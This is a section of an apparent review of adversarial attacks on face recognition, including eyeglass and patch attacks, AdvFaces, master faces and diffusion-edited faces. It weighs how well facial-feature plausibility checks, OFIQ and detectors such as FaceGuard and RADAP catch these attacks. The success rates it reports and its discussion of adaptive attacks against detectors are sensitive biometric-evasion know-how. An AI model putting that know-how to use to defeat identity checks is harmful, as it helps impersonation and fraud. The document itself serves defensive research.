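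### Glasses, hats and patches

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues demonstrated a physical attack using eyeglasses. Wang and colleagues collected 40 papers on physical attacks from 2016 to 2024, covering glasses, hats, stickers, masks and light shone on the face. Most of the tests took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the lighting and camera position. Only four of the studies Wang and colleagues cite tested attacks in uncontrolled conditions, for example by trying to unlock ordinary smartphones.

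Whether a part check detects such an object depends mainly on what the object hides. A patch over the mouth hides a part that the check looks for. A forehead sticker and clear glasses both leave the eyes, nose and mouth visible. A hat may hide the top of the head, but many genuine users wear hats. Staff at a passport gate can ask everyone to take off hats and glasses, but few people would buy a phone that didn't unlock for people wearing glasses.

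Some newer patches are hard to see. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, altered a square covering 14% of the picture. They chose its position partly to make the changes less noticeable, and adjusted the brightness of pixels while preserving their basic colour. In a white-box test on face photographs, four networks misidentified the face as the person the attacker had chosen in 94.5% to 99.4% of cases. Two older kinds of conspicuous patch succeeded in 97.7% to 100% of cases, so hiding the patch lowered the success rate only slightly.

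Dutta and Zhang also showed 28 people pairs of original and altered pictures. The viewers picked out the altered picture in 4.2% of the pairs with the new patches and 94.5% of the pairs with patches made by another method. All the viewers had a background in machine learning, and most already knew about adversarial images, so they should have been better than average at spotting them. A check for facial parts would find the eyes, nose and mouth in their expected places.

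It is less clear that these patches would still work when photographed. Printed versions succeeded 70% of the time on average, but they were tested in pictures of objects, not faces.

### Faint changes and shifted landmarks

Faint changes spread over a whole photograph also leave the parts of the face in place, so Tao and colleagues designed AmI to examine the recogniser instead of the picture. In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) trained a network to change photographs more selectively. It adds a faint mask that is strongest around the eyebrows, eyeballs and nose.

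The training aimed to fool FaceNet, keep the changes small, and stop another network from telling the result apart from a real photograph. The last aim amounts to building a plausibility check into the attack. When the researchers left it out, the altered faces had visible flaws.

Deb and colleagues then tested the attack on FaceNet and on four recognisers not used in the training, two of them commercial. The table shows how often each attack stopped a recogniser from matching two photographs of the same person, with the threshold set for a false accept rate of 0.1%. The landmark attack, GFLM, warps the image to move points such as the corners of the mouth. PGD changes pixels across the whole image.

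| Recogniser | AdvFaces | Shifted landmarks | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.67% | 23.34% | 99.70% |
| SphereFace | 97.22% | 29.49% | 99.34% |
| ArcFace | 64.53% | 3.43% | 33.25% |
| Commercial product A | 82.98% | 8.89% | 18.74% |
| Commercial product B | 60.71% | 5.05% | 1.49% |
| Average structural similarity to the original | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

The landmark attack is the only one of the three that deliberately changes the geometry of the face, so it should be the easiest for a part check to catch. It was also the least effective against four of the five recognisers. Deb and colleagues explain that modern recognisers tolerate this kind of distortion. Their test may understate the attack, because they developed a rival method and had to train a new classifier to run it. Even so, moving facial features seems to be a less effective way to attack a recogniser than changing their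 texture.

The PGD images had a structural similarity of only 0.29, so a person would probably notice noise over the whole picture. But measurements of the eyes and mouth might still fall within the normal range.

AdvFaces was much worse at impersonation. Depending on the recogniser, it got the altered photograph matched to a chosen other person between 19.85% and 24.30% of the time. An entrance that locks people out after a few failed attempts would stop many of these attacks, but a watchlist camera that misses a face may not capture it again.

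### Edited and generated faces

Other attacks make visible changes that look natural. Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, used an image generator to change one or two visible traits in each photograph, choosing those they estimated mattered most to a recogniser. They report an 80.5% success rate for impersonation against black-box recognisers. They stopped at two traits because changing more made some of the faces unrealistic, so a part check could at least limit how many traits an attacker changes.

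Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, asked how far a face could change and still belong to the same person. They used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. Changing these numbers in particular directions alters the pose, age, gender, smile or eyeglasses. The researchers limited the combined change as follows:

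(pose/0.5)² + (age/0.5)² + (gender/0.2)² + (smile/0.8)² + (glasses/0.5)² ≤ 1

For example, a change of 0.3 in pose and 0.4 in smile gives 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, which is within the limit. Adding a change of 0.4 in glasses brings the total to 1.25, which exceeds the limit.

Pérez and colleagues attacked 5,000 faces in a collection of 100,000 generated people. ArcFace still identified 84.9% of them correctly, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9% and 71.0%. The attacks relied most on changing the glasses. The recognisers made more mistakes in larger collections because there were more people to confuse.

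These results depend on how much the face is allowed to change. When the researchers allowed changes eight times as large, ArcFace's accuracy fell to 4.1%, but they warn that such changes could turn the face into a different person's. They set the limit by looking at many generated faces themselves, not by asking a panel of viewers. If other people would have set a lower limit, some of the recognisers' "mistakes" were reasonable answers.

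Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Wang and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, steer this process towards a natural-looking face that recognisers match to the wrong person. They report that the method transfers to unfamiliar recognisers better than earlier methods do, and also works against the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun. They aim to protect people who post photographs online from unwanted tracking, so the "attacker" may be someone who wants privacy.

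Even with diffusion, attackers find it difficult to achieve high success rates consistently across recognisers, according to *Adv-TGD* (2026), which uses text to guide the changes. *DiffAttack* (2026) describes earlier diffusion attacks as inefficient because they often need many rounds of optimisation or new training for each target. Neither problem produces unrealistic features that a part check could detect. Most attacks that use face generators also explicitly penalise images that look unnatural to people, according to *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025).

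### One face that matches many people

A master face is a generated face that a recogniser matches to many different people. The attacker doesn't need a photograph of the victim, and instead hopes that the victim is one of those people.

Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues searched faces generated by StyleGAN for those most similar to everyone in a collection (*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, 2021). A typical result, called a master face, matched between 10 and 50 people, including men and women of different ages and ethnicities. The researchers suggest that embeddings are unevenly spread, and that a master face lies in a crowded region, close to many people's embeddings.

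In the most successful test on the LFW collection, the share of false matches rose from 3.3% with ordinary strangers to 34.7% with the master face. The attacker had found that face using the same recogniser and a different part of LFW. Attacks on another collection, MOBIO, mostly produced no false matches. When an attack developed on a single recogniser was tested on both a different recogniser and a different collection, its false match rate was higher than the ordinary rate in only one of 48 cases.

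The thresholds were also lenient. The researchers set them near the point where false matches and false rejections are equally common, so ArcFace wrongly matched 12.3% of ordinary strangers on LFW. A system set to accept one stranger in a thousand should be much harder to fool with a master face.

Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, showed that an attacker can start with his own photograph. They made nine altered versions of one face, which look identical to a casual observer. Together, these matched between 57.27% and 58.5% of the people in a test collection, compared with 43.82% for nine generated master faces in earlier work. The white-box attack targeted FaceNet and required every image to pass the MTCNN face detector, so it already included a simple check that the input is a face.

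A check for facial parts cannot distinguish a good master face from an ordinary portrait, because both show one complete face. But a master face matches too many people, so an operator could look for one by comparing each new image with the whole collection, whatever name the user claims, and raising an alarm if the image matches dozens of people.

### Faults that give generated faces away

A finer check might still catch some generated faces by the misplaced landmarks that Yang and colleagues used, by mismatched reflections in the eyes, or by irregularly shaped pupils. If these faults were common, the check could reject master faces and StyleGAN variants even though they look convincing at first sight.

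But these faults are specific to particular generators, which keep changing. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues note that early generators produced small, poor images, while StyleGAN and its relatives produce detailed ones of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Pérez and colleagues caution that StyleGAN's output may still have flaws. A check trained on one generator's misplaced mouths may miss faces from the next, so its developers would have to measure its detection rate again for each new type of generator. Yang and colleagues' 2019 result is therefore weak evidence about faces from current diffusion models.

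These clues show that software generated the face, not that it will fool a recogniser. They do little against AdvFaces, which starts with a real photograph. AdvFaces alters the eyeballs, which might disturb a reflection, but its training penalises changes that make the photograph look artificial. An attacker who knew about a reflection test could also aim for matching reflections.

### What a perfect part check would catch

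If the extractor never made a mistake, a check that rejected every image with features outside the range of real faces, and no others, would stop static, patterns and faces with missing or badly distorted parts. This would help most where nobody is watching, such as on a phone or in an online application.

The check would still accept every adversarial image with realistic features, however good the extractor became. Most attacks designed specifically for faces produce such images, and many were trained to make them look realistic. The last column of the table gives the main result for each kind of image. The rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different recognisers and gave the attacker different amounts of knowledge.

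| Kind of image | What a person sees | Would a perfect part check reject it? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static or patterns | No face | Yes | Median confidence of up to 88.11%, tested on objects |
| Type I attack, meaningless | Noise | Yes, if it examines the original input | An autoencoder rebuilt the original person's face |
| Type I attack, realistic | A different person | No | Most images passed detectors for ordinary attacks |
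| Glasses, hats and visible patches | An object on the face | Only if it hides or distorts a part | 97.7–100% success for visible patches |
| Patches made hard to see | Almost no change | No | 94.5–99.4% success |
| Faint changes (AdvFaces) | Almost no change | No | Evasion 60.7–99.7%, impersonation 19.9–24.3% |
| Shifted landmarks | A slightly warped face | Only if the shift is unusually large | Evasion 3.4–29.5% |
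| Edited traits | A natural change in appearance | No | 80.5% success for black-box impersonation |
| StyleGAN variants | The same person with, for example, different glasses | No | Recognisers misidentified 15–29% |
| Master faces | An ordinary portrait | No | False matches rose from 3.3% to 34.7% in the most successful LFW test |

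## Can eyes, nose, mouth and head shape be extracted reliably?

Software that extracts facial features works well on clear photographs of people facing the camera. It makes larger errors when someone turns away, when something covers the face or when the picture is blurry, and those errors carry over to any plausibility check that uses it. An attacker can cause more errors, but ordinary photographs may already produce enough to make the check unusable.

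### Placing the landmarks

Many current landmark models use heatmaps. The software crops the face to a standard size, and a neural network produces one map for each landmark, with high values where that landmark probably lies. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OccFace*, turn each map into a position by taking a weighted average:

weight of a cell = e^(its value) / (sum of e^(value) over all cells)

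landmark position = sum of (weight × cell position)

Researchers test such models on photographs in which people have marked the correct points. The usual score is the normalised mean error:

NME = (1/P) Σ |predicted point − correct point| / d

P is the number of landmarks and d is a reference distance, usually between the outer corners of the eyes. If d is 100 pixels, an error of 4% means the landmarks are 4 pixels off on average.

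A common test collection, WFLW, has 10,000 photographs with 98 landmarks each. It also records which faces have a large pose, a covered part, unusual light or blur (*FAHCD-Net*, 2026). The table shows the errors of two recent models, as reported in *RCFormer* (Kumar, Kumar and Garg, 2026) and *FGTBT* (2026). The first row comes from the easier part of another collection, 300W.

| Photographs | Kumar and colleagues | *FGTBT* |
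|---|---|---|
| 300W, common | 2.40% | 2.71% |
| WFLW, all | 3.73% | 4.42% |
| WFLW, difficult light | 3.71% | 4.47% |
| WFLW, blur | 4.36% | 5.02% |
| WFLW, covered parts | 4.38% | 5.48% |
| WFLW, large pose | 6.48% | 7.43% |

Large head poses make extraction less reliable, while difficult light hardly matters. *FGTBT* compares nine models from 2018 onwards, and all nine had their largest error on large poses. The oldest had an error of 10.24% on these poses, and models have improved a lot since.

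An error of 6.48% can still distort a measurement enough for a check to reject a real face. Suppose a woman's mouth is 0.70 times as wide as the distance between her eyes, and the check accepts ratios from 0.6 to 1.3. If the model places each corner of her mouth too far in by 0.065 of that distance, the measured ratio is 0.57 and the check rejects her.

Papers also report a failure rate, the share of faces whose average error exceeds a limit, usually 10%. Kumar and colleagues report 1.65% on WFLW. On COFW, a test set of 507 photographs of partly covered faces, *FreqFLD* (2026) reports 0.39%, or two faces.

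These rates probably understate the problem for a part check, because averaging over the whole face can hide one badly misplaced part. Suppose 20 of the 98 landmarks outline the mouth. If they are off by 30% and the other 78 by 2%, the average is (20 × 30 + 78 × 2) / 98 = 7.7%. This face still counts as a success, even though the mouth is misplaced. The tests also supply a box around each face, so the rates don't include failures to detect a face.

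### Labelling the pixels

Face parsing gives an area instead of points, so researchers score it by how well the model's area for each part overlaps with the correct one. They use two measures:

F1 = 2 × shared pixels / (pixels the model marked + pixels in the correct area)

IoU = shared pixels / pixels in either area

If an eye covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels, 90 of them correctly, F1 is 180/200 = 90% and IoU is 90/110 = 82%.

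Those are close to the current figures for the celebrity portraits in CelebAMask-HQ. *DIME* (2026) reports an average F1 of 90.12% and an average IoU of 82.80%. On another collection, LaPa, it reports an average F1 of 94.27% and an average IoU of 89.71%. Progress is now slow, since *PaCo-FR* (2025) had already reached an F1 of 93.91% on LaPa.

The two collections label different sets of parts. According to *DisFaceRep* (2025), LaPa has 11 labels, including the background, while CelebAMask-HQ has 19 and adds ears, accessories and clothing. Some of these appear in few photographs, so models have few examples to learn from. *PixelArena* (2025) describes a model that improved results on CelebAMask-HQ by handling rare parts specifically.

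Thin parts are harder to extract accurately because a small placement error affects a larger share of them. If a model places a 40-pixel-high nose one pixel too low, it still gets 39 of 40 rows right, for an F1 of 97.5%. The same mistake on a 6-pixel-high eyebrow leaves 5 of 6 rows right, for an F1 of 83.3%. *Mask-Guided Multi-Task Network for Face Attribute Recognition* (2026) reports an average F1 of 89.02%, with trouble on eyebrows and the edges of parts. That score is based on agreement with another model's labels, not a person's.

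The reliability of a check that counts facial parts depends on how often the software misses an eye completely or marks a third one. Average overlap does not measure this. A model that outlined 99 eyes almost perfectly and missed the hundredth would score only slightly lower than one that found all 100.

### Where the head ends

Head shape is harder to extract than eyes or a mouth, partly because people would disagree about where to mark it. A corner of the mouth is a definite place, but a landmark halfway along the jaw would look equally right a little further up or down the jawline. Kumar and colleagues found that their model rated ambiguous facial boundaries as unreliable, along with covered and poorly visible areas. They also think that ambiguity in the hand-marked points limits how far the measured error can fall.

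The upper half of the head's outline is harder to extract reliably. The usual sets of landmarks follow the jaw but not the top of the head, and Xiang and colleagues note that none of the standard human face datasets marks the ears. Face parsing can find the outer edge of the hair, but a tall hairstyle extends well beyond the skull. A headscarf can hide the hair, the ears and much of the jaw, so even a careful person would have to guess where the head ends.

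The tight crop that a recogniser receives often cuts off the hair and ears, so a check on head shape would need the original photograph. Even that may not show the whole head if the phone was held close to the face. The check could safely reject a head outline that runs through the mouth. But if it allowed only a narrow range of head heights or widths, it would mostly reject people because of their hair and clothes.

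### Parts that are not in the picture

Many landmark models return a complete set of points for any crop. For example, a model that computes each point as a weighted average of positions will always produce a point, because the weights add up to 1 whatever the picture contains.

Suppose a heatmap is a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. For a clear corner of an eye, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, which gives a position of 0.2 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 3. For a blank wall, every weight might be 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 3. The positions are the same, so a check that uses only positions would find an eye corner in both pictures.

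It could instead look at how widely the weights spread, which differs greatly between these two maps. That helps with a blank wall but less with a covered face, because researchers train landmark models to fill in hidden parts. Kumar and colleagues' model divides the face into a grid of 16 by 16 cells. For each cell, it calculates one description that includes the cell's own contents and another from the rest of the face only. It then mixes them:

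description used = (1 − α) × description with own contents + α × description from the rest

The more the two descriptions differ, the larger α becomes. If a scarf covers the mouth and α is 0.8, most of the description comes from the surrounding face. The model can then place a mouth roughly where this person's mouth should be, which is useful for animation. But a plausibility check has to determine whether the photograph shows a mouth at all, and the model can report a mouth that isn't visible.

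A high α might be a useful warning, since α rises where part of the picture does not fit the rest of the face. But it also rises at blurred and ambiguous edges, so it would cause false alarms. Kumar and colleagues used it only to place landmarks more accurately.

Another remedy is to make the model estimate whether each point is visible. Xiang and colleagues report that existing models often provide no reliable estimate. Their model did this better than the two they compared it with, but its F1 score was only 0.49. If 100 points were hidden and the model marked 100 as hidden, about 49 of those marks would be correct. Its average landmark error was 2.71% for visible points and 5.22% for hidden ones.

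Only 13% of the images in that test collection are photographs of real people, so the numbers may differ for ordinary portraits. The rest show avatars, animals, robots and other faces, because the researchers want one model that can find landmarks on all of them. A model that finds two eyes and a mouth on a robot would be a poor way to check whether an image shows a person.

Ordinary objects can also have parts that resemble facial features. People readily see faces in electrical sockets, car fronts and tree bark, a tendency called pareidolia. Face detectors trained on real people respond to such pictures much less often than to portraits, and many of their false detections are of things that don't look like faces to people. But if a detector does pass a socket with two round holes above a slot, tests of symmetry and arrangement might accept it too, so the check would also need to examine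 texture.

### The face image quality standard

OFIQ, the open-source reference software for the photograph quality standard ISO/IEC 29794-5, is the nearest thing to a part check in regular use. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* reports that its use is growing around the world. Version 1.1.0 calculates 27 separate measures and one overall score, according to *ofiqpy*, a Python version of the software.

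Unlike a recogniser, OFIQ can report that there is no face. UNICEF's *python-ofiq*, which lets Python programs run OFIQ, treats a failure to detect a face as an error rather than a low score. ISO/IEC's standard *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025) lists a step that marks covered areas, separate from face parsing.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that make these measurements. The table lists the questions for a part check alongside the standard's components and the number of test images. Yang (2023) lists the components from a draft of the standard, and *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of images.

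| Question | Component in the standard | NIST test images |
|---|---|---|
| Is there one face? | Single face present | 92 |
| Are there two eyes? | Eyes open | 107 |
| Does anything cover the eyes? | Eyes visible | 279 for glasses, 40 for sunglasses |
| Is there a mouth? | Mouth closed | 145 |
| Does anything cover the mouth or face? | Mouth occlusion, face occlusion | 30 |
| Is there a nose? | None of its own | None |
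| Is the head a normal size in the picture? | Head size | 40 |
| Does the head have a normal outline? | None, but "no head covering" is related | None |
| Which way does the head face? | Pose | 288 to 11,338 for turns to the side |

In the face-counting test, the two newest programs from secunet, the company that built OFIQ, missed 16.7% of the faces and found no false ones. The photographs were taken in a border-crossing setting and often showed people in the background. NIST notes that programs can miss faces because their developers set them to ignore small ones, so the miss rate for the person at the front should be lower. Of the 22 program versions tested, 19 found at most one false face in the 92 photographs.

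Measuring how far a head turns to the side was less reliable. One of the two secunet programs was off by an average of 13.8, 12.4 and 3.6 degrees on three sets of photographs. These averages count every undetected face as an error of 45 degrees. An error of 12.4 degrees would spoil any correction for head turn. If the software estimates a 30-degree turn as 42.4 degrees, the corrected distance between the eyes will be about 17% too large (cos 30° / cos 42.4° ≈ 1.17).

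For open eyes and mouths, Yang and colleagues measure how far each program's estimate of the opening differs from a person's estimate. This does not give a false alarm rate, and the sets of photographs are too small to establish one, since a test that wrongly failed 1% of genuine faces would fail only about one photograph in a set of 107. NIST has since published newer editions with results for more programs (*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*).

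In this standard, quality means usefulness to a recogniser (*FaceOracle*). OFIQ's developers dropped two measures of brightness because neither improved recognition (*Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026)). Because they were choosing measures that help match genuine photographs rather than expose altered ones, a faintly altered passport photograph with open eyes, a closed mouth and a plain background could score very well.

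The standard is also too strict in some ways for a plausibility check. A photograph of someone blinking or laughing is unsuitable for a passport but still shows a plausible face. A developer who reused these measures would have to choose new thresholds and measure how many genuine users each one rejects.

### People with unusual faces

*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) examined every measure in the standard by age, gender and skin tone. Only two varied considerably, both with skin tone. *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024) reports that NIST's tests of programs from many developers found demographic bias in several programs that measure open mouths, but only in certain programs that measure open eyes.

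Neither study covers people with facial differences, such as scars, birthmarks, paralysis or a missing eye. The evidence about them comes mainly from their own accounts. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) surveyed 60 people. Among those who had tried passport e-gates, 12% said the gates had never worked for them and 27% said they always did. For bank apps and similar secure apps, 14% said face recognition never worked and 21% said it always did. For unlocking a phone, 8% said it never worked and 19% reported no problems.

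These percentages are not failure rates for the technology. The group recruited volunteers through social media and its member organisations, could not verify their answers, and did not survey people without facial differences for comparison. Respondents often did not know why a system had refused them, so the cause could have been the face detector, a quality test, the recogniser or an unrelated fault.

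Their descriptions do suggest which tests cause trouble. One person said passport photo booths never work for them because one of their eyes looks closed. Another said a phone kept prompting them to raise their chin, and blamed their small, receding jaw. A third has to wear sunglasses because of an eye condition, and their phone sometimes fails to recognise them. A bank's app refused one respondent, who said "it would not approve that I was human". Another could not complete a background check for a job because identity apps did not accept their face as real.

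In *Failures in Face Recognition*, the computer security writer Schneier points to similar accounts in WIRED magazine from people who say failed face checks kept them from public or financial services. He blames engineers who considered too narrow a range of faces.

A better extractor would solve only some of these problems. In the survey, 77% of respondents said that their condition makes their face look asymmetric. If a test required symmetry, measuring their faces more accurately would make it more likely to reject them. Someone with one eye would pass a test for two eyes only if the software wrongly detected a second. Feedback may not help either. NIST gives "close mouth" and "remove eyeglasses" as examples of feedback a program could offer, but a person with a paralysed lip or permanent swelling may be unable to comply.

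An average pass rate can hide failures on people with facial differences. Face Equality International cites an estimate that 72 million people worldwide, about 0.9% of the population, have facial differences. A test could reject all of them and still pass 99% of genuine faces.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a check has six independent tests, for the left eye, right eye, nose, mouth, symmetry and head outline, and each passes 99% of genuine faces. The share that passes all six is:

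0.99⁶ = 0.941

The check therefore rejects 5.9% of genuine faces. The same calculation gives 22% for 25 tests, the number Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues automated for document photographs. For six tests together to reject only 1% of genuine faces, each could reject only about 0.17%.

Real tests share a face detector and landmarks, so they are not independent, and one blurry photograph may fail all six. If each test rejects 1% of photographs, the whole check rejects between 1%, if the same photographs fail every test, and 6%, if no photograph fails more than one.

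The chance that a second attempt succeeds depends on why the first one failed. If failures were random, only 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.3%, of genuine users would fail twice in a row. A user who blinked will probably pass on the second attempt, but one whose face falls outside the permitted range will fail every time.

Attacks may also be much rarer than the one in a thousand assumed earlier for a busy entrance. Suppose a system receives a million images, of which 100 are attacks, and its check performs as well as AmI did in its designers' tests, with a detection rate of 94% and a false alarm rate of 9.91%:

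true alarms = 100 × 0.94 = 94

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.0991 ≈ 99,090

Only about one alarm in 1,055 is real. The next table keeps the detection rate at 94% and changes the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.91% | 94 | 99,090 | 1 in 1,055 |
| 5.9% (the six tests) | 94 | About 58,500 | About 1 in 620 |
| 0.1% | 94 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
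| 0.01% | 94 | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

Even at 0.1%, which would be an excellent result for a part check, more than nine alarms in ten concern honest people.

Operators can loosen the thresholds to reduce false alarms, which weakens the check only against attacks that distort a face moderately. Suppose the ratio of mouth width to eye distance follows a bell curve, and 99% of genuine faces lie between 0.6 and 1.3. Widening the permitted range to 0.5–1.4 would cut false alarms from 1% to about 0.1%, but the check would then accept an altered face with a ratio of 1.35. It would still reject a pattern with no mouth, unless the extractor wrongly reported one, and it would still miss a faint alteration that leaves the mouth unchanged.

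Wider ranges also help people with facial differences less than the bell curve suggests, because unusual faces can lie far outside even those ranges. A rule that requires two eyes has no range to widen, so the operator would have to drop it or allow exceptions.

NIST's face-counting test shows a similar trade-off in real software. One version of a program from Neurotechnology missed 2.5% of faces but reported 42 false ones per 100 images. The next version reported no false faces but missed 9.9% of real ones.

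An operator can also keep the strict limits and send everyone who fails to a guard or another way of proving who they are. Schneier wants such alternatives to be easy to reach. In the example with a million images, a guard who spent ten seconds on each alarm would need about 275 hours to find the 94 real ones. The guard would also stop some people who fail the check every time. One survey respondent said they dread e-gates because a failure means facing a border officer, who will probably comment on their face.

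## Do detectors that name no facial features do better?

A check that measures eyes and mouths depends on the software that finds them. Some detectors instead learn from examples what an altered image looks like, and others examine how the picture was captured. Most of these still need software to locate and align the face, but a slightly misplaced lip or jaw line should affect them much less.

### Following an image through the recogniser

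*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that reads the recogniser's inner layers, as AmI does, but does not look for neurons tied to the eyes or nose. The recogniser processes an image in 16 blocks of layers. After each block, the detector measures how far the image's description is from a typical description of each of 500 known people. The resulting 8,000 distances (16 × 500) show how the image's description changes through the network, and a small neural network classifies that pattern as normal or abnormal.

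An invented example with three blocks and two people shows the idea:

| Image | Distance from Ben after each block | Distance from Ann after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, unaltered | 9, 5, 2 | 9, 8, 8 |
| Ben, altered to pass as Ann | 9, 6, 8 | 9, 8, 2 |
| Ben, altered until the recogniser just gets him wrong | 9, 5, 5.0 | 9, 7, 4.9 |

In the second row, the image looks like Ben at first, then suddenly ends up close to Ann. The third path has no such jump and could come from a poor but genuine photograph.

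The results are consistent with this. Massoli and colleagues trained the detector on three attacks that make a network choose the wrong name from a list, then tested it on a different kind of attack, which changes a photograph until its embedding is close to somebody else's. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best AUC was 0.98 when the attacker tried to match a particular person, but only 0.70 when the attacker accepted a match with any wrong person.

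When the attacker targeted a particular person, the unseen attack raised the share of mismatched pairs that the recogniser accepted from about 4% to more than 92%. Massoli and colleagues did not try an attack designed to fool both the recogniser and the detector. The detector also measures distances from 500 particular people, so enrolling somebody new would probably mean retraining it.

### FaceGuard makes its own attacks

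Detectors trained on known attacks often miss new ones. Deb and colleagues designed FaceGuard to avoid this by inventing attacks during training. It consists of three networks that learn together from real photographs:

1. A generator adds a faint pattern to a photograph so that FaceNet no longer matches it to the same person. It has to keep the change small and realistic, and produce varied patterns for the same photograph.
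2. A detector learns to distinguish the altered photographs from the originals.
3. A purifier learns to remove the pattern.

In use, the detector examines each image. If it finds nothing suspicious, the image goes straight to the recogniser. Otherwise the purifier cleans it first.

Deb and colleagues compared FaceGuard with other detectors on LFW photographs. Half the photographs were altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The other detectors in this table were trained on the attacks FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which use the recogniser's gradient to calculate changes to pixels. FaceGuard was trained without any ready-made attacks.

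| Detector | FGSM, PGD and DeepFool | AdvFaces | Shifted landmarks | Edited traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 92.2–94.5% | 68.6% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Massoli and colleagues, better version | 74.6–94.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FaceGuard | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Massoli and colleagues, because all the attacks were evasion attacks, which their detector handles worst. AdvFaces was also not entirely new to FaceGuard, because Deb helped develop both and both train a generator to add a faint, realistic pattern. The last two columns are stronger evidence that FaceGuard can catch unfamiliar attacks.

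FaceGuard wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 genuine photographs, a false alarm rate of 0.31%, and missed 46 of 54,984 altered ones. If these rates held for a million images with 100 attacks among them, FaceGuard would raise about 3,055 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 32 would be real. At AmI's published rates, one alarm in 1,055 would be real.

A false alarm also does less harm if the system cleans the photograph instead of rejecting it. With FaceGuard, ArcFace's match rate on unaltered pairs fell only from 99.82% to 99.81%. FaceGuard raised the average match rate under the six attack methods from 34.27% to 77.46%, so more than a fifth of the altered photographs still failed to match, even though the detector had caught nearly all of them.

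All the altered images had passed through attack software, which may have left traces that the untouched photographs lacked. FaceGuard could have achieved such high detection rates on very different attacks by detecting those traces. One could test this by running genuine photographs through the same software without changing the face and checking whether FaceGuard flags them.

An ablation also gives a reason to worry about adaptive attacks. The generator normally learns to fool a separate network that judges realism, not the detector. When Deb and colleagues trained the generator to fool the detector instead, the detector was right only 50% of the time on AdvFaces images. Both networks were still learning, so this was not an attack on the finished detector, but it shows how much FaceGuard's training depends on the generator not trying to fool the detector. The published tests did not include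 adaptive attacks or impersonation attempts.

### Training on real faces and artificial noise

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, trained a detector without attack software or a recogniser. They added three kinds of disturbance to half of their real photographs and trained the detector to tell the two halves apart. One disturbance changes pixels independently, another changes small blocks of pixels together, and the third adds faintly coloured patches near the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers used landmarks to place these patches, so the training design used facial features even though the finished detector names none.

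The detector divides its view of the face into a 7 by 7 grid, scores how suspicious each of the 49 areas is, and uses the highest score. Averaging could hide a small fault. If one area scores 0.98 and the other 48 score 0.02, the average is only about 0.04.

The researchers then tested it on ten attacks against ArcFace. For the eight that follow a recogniser's gradient, the AUC was at least 0.997 on LFW and between 0.917 and 0.997 on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other two, which use image generators to add make-up, were tested on CelebA-HQ, where the AUCs were 0.966 and 0.897. By contrast, an ordinary detector trained on FGSM caught 99.9% of PGD images but none from one of the make-up attacks.

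Most of the gain on the make-up attacks came from the artificial disturbances. When the researchers replaced them with FGSM images and kept the rest of the design, the AUC fell to 0.521 and 0.508, which is close to guessing.

However, the detector's performance depended heavily on the photographs used to train it. The version trained on LFW failed to detect altered images from CelebA-HQ, so a company could not assume that a detector trained on public portraits would work with its own cameras. The attacks in these tests also targeted only ArcFace, so the results do not show what would happen if an attacker tried to fool the detector too.

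### Finding and covering a patch

*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) addresses visible patches and tests an adaptive attack. Its system uses a segmentation network to mark the pixels in a patch, covers them, and gives the rest of the face to a recogniser trained on partly covered faces. It looks for the patch instead of checking that each part of the face is present.

The training patches had random, irregular shapes and were all made with one attack method, aimed at evasion, against one recogniser. The tests used glasses, stickers and respirator masks, and included impersonation, three other attack methods and other recognisers. For example, when the attacker wore glasses, the system named the right person 91.39% of the time under evasion and 91.42% under impersonation.

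An attacker who knows about the segmentation network can easily fool it. To counter this, Liu and colleagues divide its output into an 8 by 8 grid of squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. If the network marks more than 14 of a square's 196 pixels as part of a patch, the system covers the whole square. An attacker whose patch fills a square must therefore hide at least 182 of its pixels from the network to keep the square uncovered.

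The table shows how often the system named the right person under evasion attacks. Without a defence, it was right less than 1% of the time for each of the three objects.

| Object | Ordinary attack, no grid | Adaptive attack, no grid | Ordinary attack, with grid | Adaptive attack, with grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 91.39% | 16.45% | 84.72% | 82.85% |
| Sticker | 92.55% | 71.90% | 91.28% | 91.15% |
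| Respirator mask | 87.46% | 4.61% | 83.55% | 81.81% |

The drop from 91.39% to 16.45% shows how misleading a test without an adaptive attack can be. The grid seems to solve the problem with only a modest drawback, but it adds another yes-or-no step that gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Liu and colleagues describe a smooth substitute for the segmentation network's threshold, but not for the grid's. If their attack could not follow a gradient through the grid, a better attack might succeed more often.

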